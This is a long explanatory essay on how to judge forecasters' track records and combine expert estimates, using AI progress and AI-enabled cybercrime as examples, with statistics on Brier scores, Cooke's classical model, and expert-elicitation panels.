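Suppose Ann really is better than Ben, and would lead by an average of 0.02 over an endless run of questions. On single questions the difference between their scores varies a lot, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.15. Both figures are illustrative. The standard error, which is the typical effect of luck on the average difference, shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, *n*:

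standard error = 0.15 ÷ √*n*

Researchers often want a gap of about two standard errors before they stop attributing it to luck. For a gap of 0.02, 0.02 = 2 × 0.15 ÷ √*n*, so √*n* is 15 and *n*, the number of questions, is 225. Even after 225 questions, Ann's measured lead would fall below 0.02, and so miss that threshold, about half the time.

A shorter record still provides some evidence. The table uses the same figures and assumes that one of the two is better by 0.02 and that the bank doesn't know which. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of whoever is ahead.

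| Shared questions | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 25 | 75% | 3 |
| 100 | 91% | 10 |
| 225 | 98% | 43 |

At one question a week, 225 questions would take more than four years. Identifying a bad forecaster takes much less time. If the true difference were 0.06, the bank would need only 25 questions.

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. If Ann and Ben answer 225 questions that all depend on how quickly AI improves, whoever guessed right about the speed will win most of them, so the bank will in effect have compared them on a single question.

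### Are superforecasters better than experts?

Tetlock published his first large set of results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Regional specialists did little better than random guessing when predicting events in their own regions. People who drew on many theories and sources ("foxes") consistently did better than people with one big theory ("hedgehogs"). In the following decade IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, identified the most accurate amateurs and called them superforecasters. In November 2013 a *Washington Post* column reported that the top forecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30%.

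In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run a research consultancy, investigate the source of that famous figure. They found that an unpublished study did report a difference of 35%, but it combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. It gave more weight to amateurs with better past scores and made other adjustments that helped them, while the analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. A fairer comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which wasn't statistically significant. Yagudin also helps lead a group that sells forecasts, so this conclusion deserves a bit more weight because it went against his interests.

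Two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, replied. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler stand by a figure of 34.7% over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, but they say it compares Good Judgment's best methods with the analysts' market. Those methods used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. The superforecasters didn't have their own prediction market until the following year, when it did about as well as the method behind the 34.7%. A superforecasters' market would therefore plausibly have beaten the analysts' market, but nobody ran the two on the same questions.

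So the two sides mostly agree about the facts. The 34.7% figure is better evidence for a method of combining forecasts than for the skill of one kind of forecaster. The analysts also may not have been experts on what they were forecasting, since a specialist in one country could bet on questions about another. The 10% advantage may be real too, because 139 questions could easily be too few to confirm an advantage of that size.

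Other comparisons are mixed. IFP mentions a project on 217 questions about infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American intelligence called the risk of an invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put it above 50% until mid-February 2022.

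Even if forecasters and experts were equally good, a novice official might have a reason to prefer the forecasters. Their scores are public, so the official can quickly find one of the best. The best expert may be better still, but the official doesn't know who that is and will probably end up with an average one. But officials want more from an adviser than a probability. If a superforecaster told the bank there was a 30% chance of a break-in this year, the bank would still need somebody who knows what to fix.

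### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of those questions were about politics and had answers within a year or so. Forecasts about whether AI will kill everyone are different, as Tetlock was among the first to point out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find.

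From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. It asked 172 questions, some about 2024 and some about 2100, and paid people for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, it also asked participants to predict each other's answers.

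The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. A catastrophe here falls short of extinction but is still enormous.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the superforecasters' median estimate for the chance of extinction was 0.38%. (A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people who disagreed even more, with one side at 20% and the other at 0.12%.) People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. That is a little suspicious, since knowing a lot about language models shouldn't make someone more worried about nuclear war. Perhaps some people find the world more dangerous than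 others do.

Hardly anyone changed their mind, despite months of discussion and the money. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning was hard to remember. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect who agreed to take part.

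People who were better at predicting the other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment in general, or they may have noticed what most people thought and agreed with it, which doesn't help if most people are wrong.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be luck. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

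Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Using the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That probably beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

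Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
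|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The four results are not independent, because they had a common cause. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a model that gets better at one kind of mathematics tends to get better at another. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent. The combined ratio is probably more than 3.7 but far less than 65.

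On climate technology, the experts overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which happened to make them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. An official who saw only the AI forecasts might credit the experts' accuracy to insight, when some of it came from the enthusiasm that people often have for their own subject.

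### Does short-run accuracy say anything about the long run?

The most accurate people on the first 38 questions did not share a view of the danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

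A record of 38 questions is so short that, on the illustrative figures above, the better of two forecasters would be behind about one time in five. That much luck could obscure a real connection between accuracy and views on risk. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, which may help. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%.

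But a longer record of the same kind might not help much. The people who were most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 short-term questions, even though they disagreed sharply about 2100. If both sides expect the same thing in 2026, the outcome has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't show which side is right. Their underlying disagreement was about what a much more capable system would do, and none of the 38 questions covered that.

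### What happened after the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which puts new questions about AI to roughly the same people every few weeks or months. The second round, in August and September 2025, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025). The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and researchers at think tanks. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between superforecasters and experts, but where they disagree, the experts usually expect more progress. The four kinds of expert didn't differ systematically in their forecasts.

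LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, a forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, which sounds respectable but doesn't reflect that the deadline was still 14 years away. Questions with closer deadlines are more revealing. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem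 by December 2027, which would score 0.86.

Todd reviewed a year and a half of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics.

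Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the worst at forecasting AI, with experts somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were a little too optimistic but closest overall. He says you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This is some evidence against discounting what people say when they stand to profit from it. Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they also see models before anybody else, and that early access seems to have mattered more in this period. The ranking also depends on which forecasts Todd chose to include. Most people, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have had a large effect on employment or economic growth.

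Superforecasters have their best records in geopolitics, where it is often right to expect things to stay as they are. AI has kept changing quickly, so the same habit has hurt their forecasts about it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster* that superforecasting ability in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

A forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Suppose someone else puts it at 3% by 2030. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts will be 0.997 divided by 0.97, or about 1.03, which is very weak evidence that their forecast was better.

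In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the panel had repeated one of its first questions. Unlike a single survey, a repeated question lets an official see which advisers changed their forecasts when the evidence changed, years before anyone knows the answer.

### A forecast that changed in three months

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has publicly revised its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The scenario included figures that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, with more data.

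Grading the forecast took judgment. The forecasters got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over the predictions themselves gave 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average. They chose the less flattering method and published a spreadsheet so that readers can apply the other one. They also admitted drawing one graph wrongly in 2025. Actual progress was 66% of the speed shown on that graph and 104% of the speed their model implied.

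Their expectations have changed several times. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the forecasters moved their even-odds date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 in Daniel Kokotajlo's case. The largest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From those figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI must be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

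They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

A forecaster who gives 4% to something that happens has either made a bad forecast or been unlucky, which is a reason to trust the model less. Admitting this within weeks is a good sign about the forecasters, because many people would have explained it away. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. If the true figure is near 1.3, the old model may not have failed by much, and the new forecast rests on a mistake.

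People can at least score the new forecast soon, since 2027 ends in about 13 months. The exception for a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but it may let the forecasters avoid being scored if progress slows and nobody can agree whether companies slowed it on purpose.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. Half of the test's questions are about numbers such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market and forecasting-site questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

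In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024, and that they had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teams that discuss a question usually do better. Good Judgment also objected that the AI systems are given the market price before they answer, and that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Forecasts that close to the price add little evidence of their own, like the followers in Goldman's example who repeat their guru's opinion. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to find fault, but the Forecasting Research Institute had already admitted the problem with the superforecasters' answers and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

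Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked which forecasters had beaten the price they were given. Of the 527 on the test, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly done better after allowing for the number of attempts. If 500 people with no skill each take a test they have a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 25 will pass. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the price.

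A forecaster who is less accurate than a prediction market can still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Alur and colleagues built a system at the investment firm Bridgewater that was slightly less accurate than busy prediction markets, but averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better accuracy than the market alone. They also found that language models are badly calibrated because their forecasts are too close to 50%. For example, a model might forecast 60% for an event whose real probability is 85%, which worsens its expected Brier score from about 0.13 to 0.19. A simple formula that pushes forecasts away from 50% corrects much of this error.

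In the most recent comparison with people, run by Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin indistinguishable from zero (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still did better than every individual system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

AI forecasts about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the open problem is how well this holds up on unusual questions, such as how likely one event would be if another occurred. Officials tend to ask this kind of question about AI, for example whether a licensing rule would make an accident less likely.

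AI systems can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in a day, so they can get past 225 in the time Ann takes to think about five. A novice can therefore use them as a cheap standard of comparison. If Ben charges for his forecasts, the bank can put the same questions to an AI system and check after a year whether Ben's forecasts were more accurate.

### Scores on security questions

Scored forecasts about security are much scarcer than scored forecasts about AI in general. One good example comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares a survey's predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were least accurate on the only security test, Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions. They expected AI to score 62%, and it scored 82%.

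Cybench measures whether AI can solve puzzles designed to have a solution. People who predicted its score well would have shown they understand how fast AI is improving at attack. The bank also needs someone who understands defence, and a forecast about whether a given safeguard will still work at the end of the year would be better evidence of that. Practitioners sometimes make checkable predictions in passing. For example, Stenberg guessed that curl would confirm close to fifty vulnerabilities in 2026, and anyone will be able to check the count in January.

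The bank could start keeping its own records. Before each test of the agent, it could ask Ann and Ben for probabilities on ten precise questions, such as whether the testers will get the agent to send a message to an outside address by Wednesday. Four tests a year would produce 40 scored forecasts from each of them, although these would give less information than 40 independent forecasts because questions about the same agent overlap. Ann and Ben shouldn't run the tests themselves, because a tester who has predicted that nothing will break can improve their score by not trying very hard. When even this would take too long, some researchers use test questions with known answers.

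### What happens when everyone copies the leader

Even if the field did all this, and everybody's scores were public and correct, listening to whoever had the best record could make people less accurate. Huang found this in a computer simulation, reported in *Track Records*.

The simulated scientists are trying to find out how often a coin lands heads. There are six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20%. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates their opinion and predicts the next toss. Some handle the evidence more carelessly than others. A scientist's track record is the average Brier score of these predictions, and everyone can see everyone else's. Each scientist then mixes their own conclusion with the average opinion of those with the best track records. Some consult only the top 5% and others as many as half, and they also differ in how much weight they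 give to others' opinions.

Huang ran this 600 times for 100 rounds and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked each other but kept their own opinions. The scientists who listened to the leaders formed less accurate beliefs. Their ranking was also a much worse guide to who was right, which gives outsiders less reason to rely on a scientist's reputation.

This happens because the early leaders are mostly lucky. After a few tosses, somebody with a mistaken opinion can easily have the best score. Others copy that person, and the mistake spreads. Longer records do little to correct it, because by then most people have similar opinions, and similar opinions get similar scores. In Huang's example, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist thinks it is 70% while another thinks it is 72%. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0004 on average. Separating them by two standard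 errors would take about 8,400 tosses, by the same method that gave 225 questions for Ann and Ben.

Huang tried two remedies. In the first, everyone waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone else, and accuracy improved greatly once they began. Waiting also made the group better at recognising who was accurate, though this advantage faded as opinions converged. In the second remedy, half of the scientists chose their advisers at random instead of by record. This kept the early leaders from dominating, but people sometimes listened to bad forecasters, and accuracy improved only modestly.

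A similar simulation by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman has a better outcome, with the least reliable people learning to rely on the most reliable ones. The simulated scientists see only the results of the advisers they chose, and they change their habits slowly, so no early leader gets a large following. Huang concludes that it matters how quickly and widely records become available. The simulation doesn't show that any real field has gone wrong in this way.

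AI security may be at risk, though, because its forecasting records are short and everyone reads the same few people. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's recent success in mathematics, a forecast the critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have understood something others missed, but so many well-known people make predictions about AI that one of them was bound to look prescient whatever happened. An official who now adopts Schmidt's opinions on everything else would be doing what Huang's scientists do in the first few rounds.

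Waiting for a longer record also works less well in AI security than in the simulation. Huang's coin has the same bias in every round, so an old prediction is as informative as a new one. By the time Ann and Ben have answered 225 questions about AI agents, most of their answers will be about models the bank no longer uses.

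## How should the estimates of untested experts be combined?

A bank that can't tell which of its advisers is best can combine their estimates. Suppose it asks ten consultants, whose forecasts have never been scored, how likely it is that someone will extract account details from its AI agent this year, and their answers range from 2% to 60%. The bank could weight the consultants equally, weight them by their results on a short exam, or start with equal weights and adjust them as events prove people right or wrong.

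### Counting everyone equally

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of these methods, traces equal weighting back to Francis Galton, the English scientist who combined fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox. Averaging has an advantage that doesn't depend on anybody's record. Say Ann puts the chance of a break-in at 90%, Ben puts it at 30%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. But the average of their forecasts is 60%, and that scores 0.16. The same thing happens with any set of forecasts:

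score of the average forecast = average score − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

Ann and Ben are each 0.3 from the mean, so the bank gains 0.09 whether or not the break-in happens. A bank that averages can therefore expect to do at least as well as one that picks an adviser at random, and it gains most when the advisers disagree. It may still do worse than the best adviser, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all the advisers share.

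Averages are less reliable for quantities with no upper limit. If three consultants estimate the damage from a break-in at $1 million, $2 million and $600 million, the average is $201 million, and nearly all of it comes from the third estimate. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that a few experts' errors are often so large that the average may never stabilize, however many experts are added. The median, $2 million here, is less sensitive to extreme estimates, but relying on it would mean ignoring the third consultant's warning, which could turn out to be right.

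### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, who wrote that paper, is better known for the "classical model", a method he developed around 1990. It tests experts on questions, often called seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the usual format. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Asked how many of 1,000 hostile e-mails got past a certain filter, Ben might say 10, 40 and 90, which makes his 90% range 10 to 90.

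If Ben is well calibrated, about nine in ten of his ranges should contain the truth. Suppose only four out of ten do. The probability that a well-calibrated expert would do that badly is

P(4 or fewer out of 10) = 0.000138 + 0.000009 + … ≈ 0.00015

or about once in 6,800 exams. (The two terms are for exactly four and exactly three.) Ten questions are plenty to expose someone this overconfident, but they are much worse at exposing milder cases. An expert whose "90%" ranges really catch the truth 70% of the time will still catch eight or more out of ten in 38% of exams.

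Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind, though his formula is approximate and also takes into account how often the true value falls above and below the expert's median. To get the expert's weight, the organiser multiplies this score by another for how informative the expert's ranges are, since anyone can capture every true value by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the organiser sets the cut-off at the level where the combined panel does best on the test questions.

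In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than narrow ranges do. Suppose Ann's ranges contain nine of the ten answers, five below her median and four above it, and the tenth answer is above her range. Cooke's formula gives her a calibration score of about 0.68. Suppose Ben's ranges contain only four answers, two on each side of his median, and of the other six, three are above his range and three below. His score is about 0.002. Even if his ranges are twice as informative as hers, she gets 99.5% of the weight. The method therefore often comes close to choosing one person. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, but one still got 98.2% of the weight because the others scored even worse.

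### Does the exam help?

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate, which shows how many experts need an exam. The exam also seems to measure real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions.

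Whether the weights improve the final estimate is more controversial. The same paper says that Cooke and a colleague compared methods on 45 past studies, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But they judged the winner by calibration multiplied by informativeness, the same formula that set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the test questions and scores the panel on the rest. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, by researchers who used the model to study sea-level rise, cites such a test on 62 studies as strong support for the model.

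*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data on 530 experts and 580 test questions. Cooke's weights, which are based on how experts do on test questions, improved the forecasts by 65% compared with combining everybody's medians equally. Combining the experts' whole ranges with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved them by 46%. So about 70% of the improvement came from asking experts how unsure they were, which doesn't require testing them.

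People who didn't invent the method are less favorable toward it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse. In Calleo's simulations, which deliberately included some bad experts, the usual version of the method, which has a cut-off, did between 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights on new questions. Without the cut-off, it did 16% to 19% better. Perhaps the bank should use the exam to reduce the influence of very overconfident people rather than to find a single winner.

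Critics also point out that the calibration score, unlike the Brier score, doesn't always reward honesty. An expert whose honest 90% ranges would contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. The expert can raise that to 0.68 by deliberately missing one, because 90% ranges are expected to miss about one answer in ten.

As with forecasting records, questions whose answers depend on a common cause aren't separate tests, so one surprise can make a good expert miss most of them. Calleo found that 18 to 21 questions in three published studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, although these figures depend on assumptions about how the questions are related. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, an exam of any length carries no more information than about 15 unrelated questions.

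### Learning from results

The exponential-weights algorithm does without an exam. Everyone starts with the same weight, and the bank follows the weighted average of their advice. After each decision, it gives each adviser a loss between 0 and 1, such as a Brier score, and updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The number η (eta) controls how strongly the bank reacts to each result. With ten advisers and ten decisions, the recommended value in theory is about 1.36. If Ann loses 0.1 on the first decision and Ben loses 0.8, their weights fall from 1 to 0.87 and 0.34, so Ann has 2.6 times as much influence as Ben on the next decision. If the bank expects to make 100 decisions, it should use about 0.43, because it has more chances to learn and can react less to each result. Ann would then have only 1.35 times Ben's influence.

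The algorithm comes with a guarantee that doesn't assume the future resembles the past. It holds even if an enemy chooses the outcomes, as long as following an average of the advice never costs more than the advisers' average loss (which is true of Brier scores). With *N* advisers and *T* decisions,

extra loss over the best adviser ≤ √((*T* ÷ 2) × ln *N*)

For ten advisers, the limit on extra loss is about 10.7 over 100 decisions, or 0.11 per decision. Over ten decisions it is about 3.4, or 0.34 each. If the best adviser loses a total of 1 over those ten, the bank could lose up to 4.4 under the guarantee, which isn't very reassuring. A refined version for Brier scores limits the extra loss to about 1.15, however many decisions there are. Over ten decisions, that is still 0.12 each, about six times Ann's 0.02 lead over Ben in the earlier example.

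When feedback is scarce, the algorithm guarantees little. With no feedback, as would happen if the bank asked only about 2050, the weights stay equal. Misleading feedback is worse. If Ann says the agent is safe and someone steals data from it undetected, the bank will record a success for Ann and trust her more.

### Delphi and IDEA

Organisers can also try to improve the estimates before combining them. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the steps. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everybody a summary of where the group agrees and disagrees, including the reasons behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity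 makes it harder for people to defer to whoever is most famous.

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months. An assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and took years. Some users of Cooke's model have a more basic objection to Delphi. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* argues that Delphi tries to eliminate uncertainty by forcing experts to agree.

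A newer version called IDEA tries to avoid this. The letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them. They share evidence and clear up what the question means, but they don't have to agree.
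3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The organiser combines these with a formula.

IDEA doesn't say how much anybody should count, so an organiser can use it with equal weights or with Cooke's.

### Two panels on AI and cybercrime

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals. They began with a small pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven stayed to the end.

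The researchers told the experts that professional forecasters gave a criminal group trying to create malware for an attack on a large company a 25% chance of success without AI. They then showed the experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

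The experts worked in two groups that the organisers had balanced by employer. The researchers published these individual answers for the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together and widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. With five people this could easily be chance, but it shows how misleading a panel's agreement can be. An official who had heard only group A would have been confident in an estimate of 58%, while one who had heard only group B would have been confident in 33%.

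The groups disagreed about what the puzzles showed. Group A thought that many criminal gangs lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than solving a puzzle, and that few gangs know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles wouldn't have settled this, and suggest experiments that compare what attackers can do with and without AI.

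The pilot had other weaknesses. Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each one. Two of the seven had misunderstood the question, and the researchers left them out of the results. Overall, the panel estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

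In December 2025 the same organisation published a much larger study. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. In each, the expected damage is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because each scenario required dozens of estimates from every expert. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the two rounds.

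The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as you might expect if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. But a low correlation doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident, since an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

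Some answers were hard to make sense of. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently having ignored that level. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. The second answer may not be a mistake, because someone who agreed with group B could think that puzzle-solving ability makes no difference.

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight, and neither study set them any test questions. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Another of their papers, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), argues that numbers are still better than words because they are easier to prove wrong.

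### Can language models stand in for experts?

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented personalities instead of a human panel, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two panels, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

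Differences like these grow when you multiply the estimates together. If one panel's figures for the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each 55% lower than another's, its estimate of total damage is 91% lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increased the total damage was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

The simulated experts also contradicted themselves. For some quantities, they estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a weaker one, even though the instructions said the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. They also estimated that current AI reduced the expected damage from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. They reasoned partly that AI tools can mislead attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in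 the original data, which by itself lowers the average.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more directly by having them predict how well an AI agent had done on a set of security problems, given other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. The predictions became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, so the panels were relying on existing information about the agents. However, the panels' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

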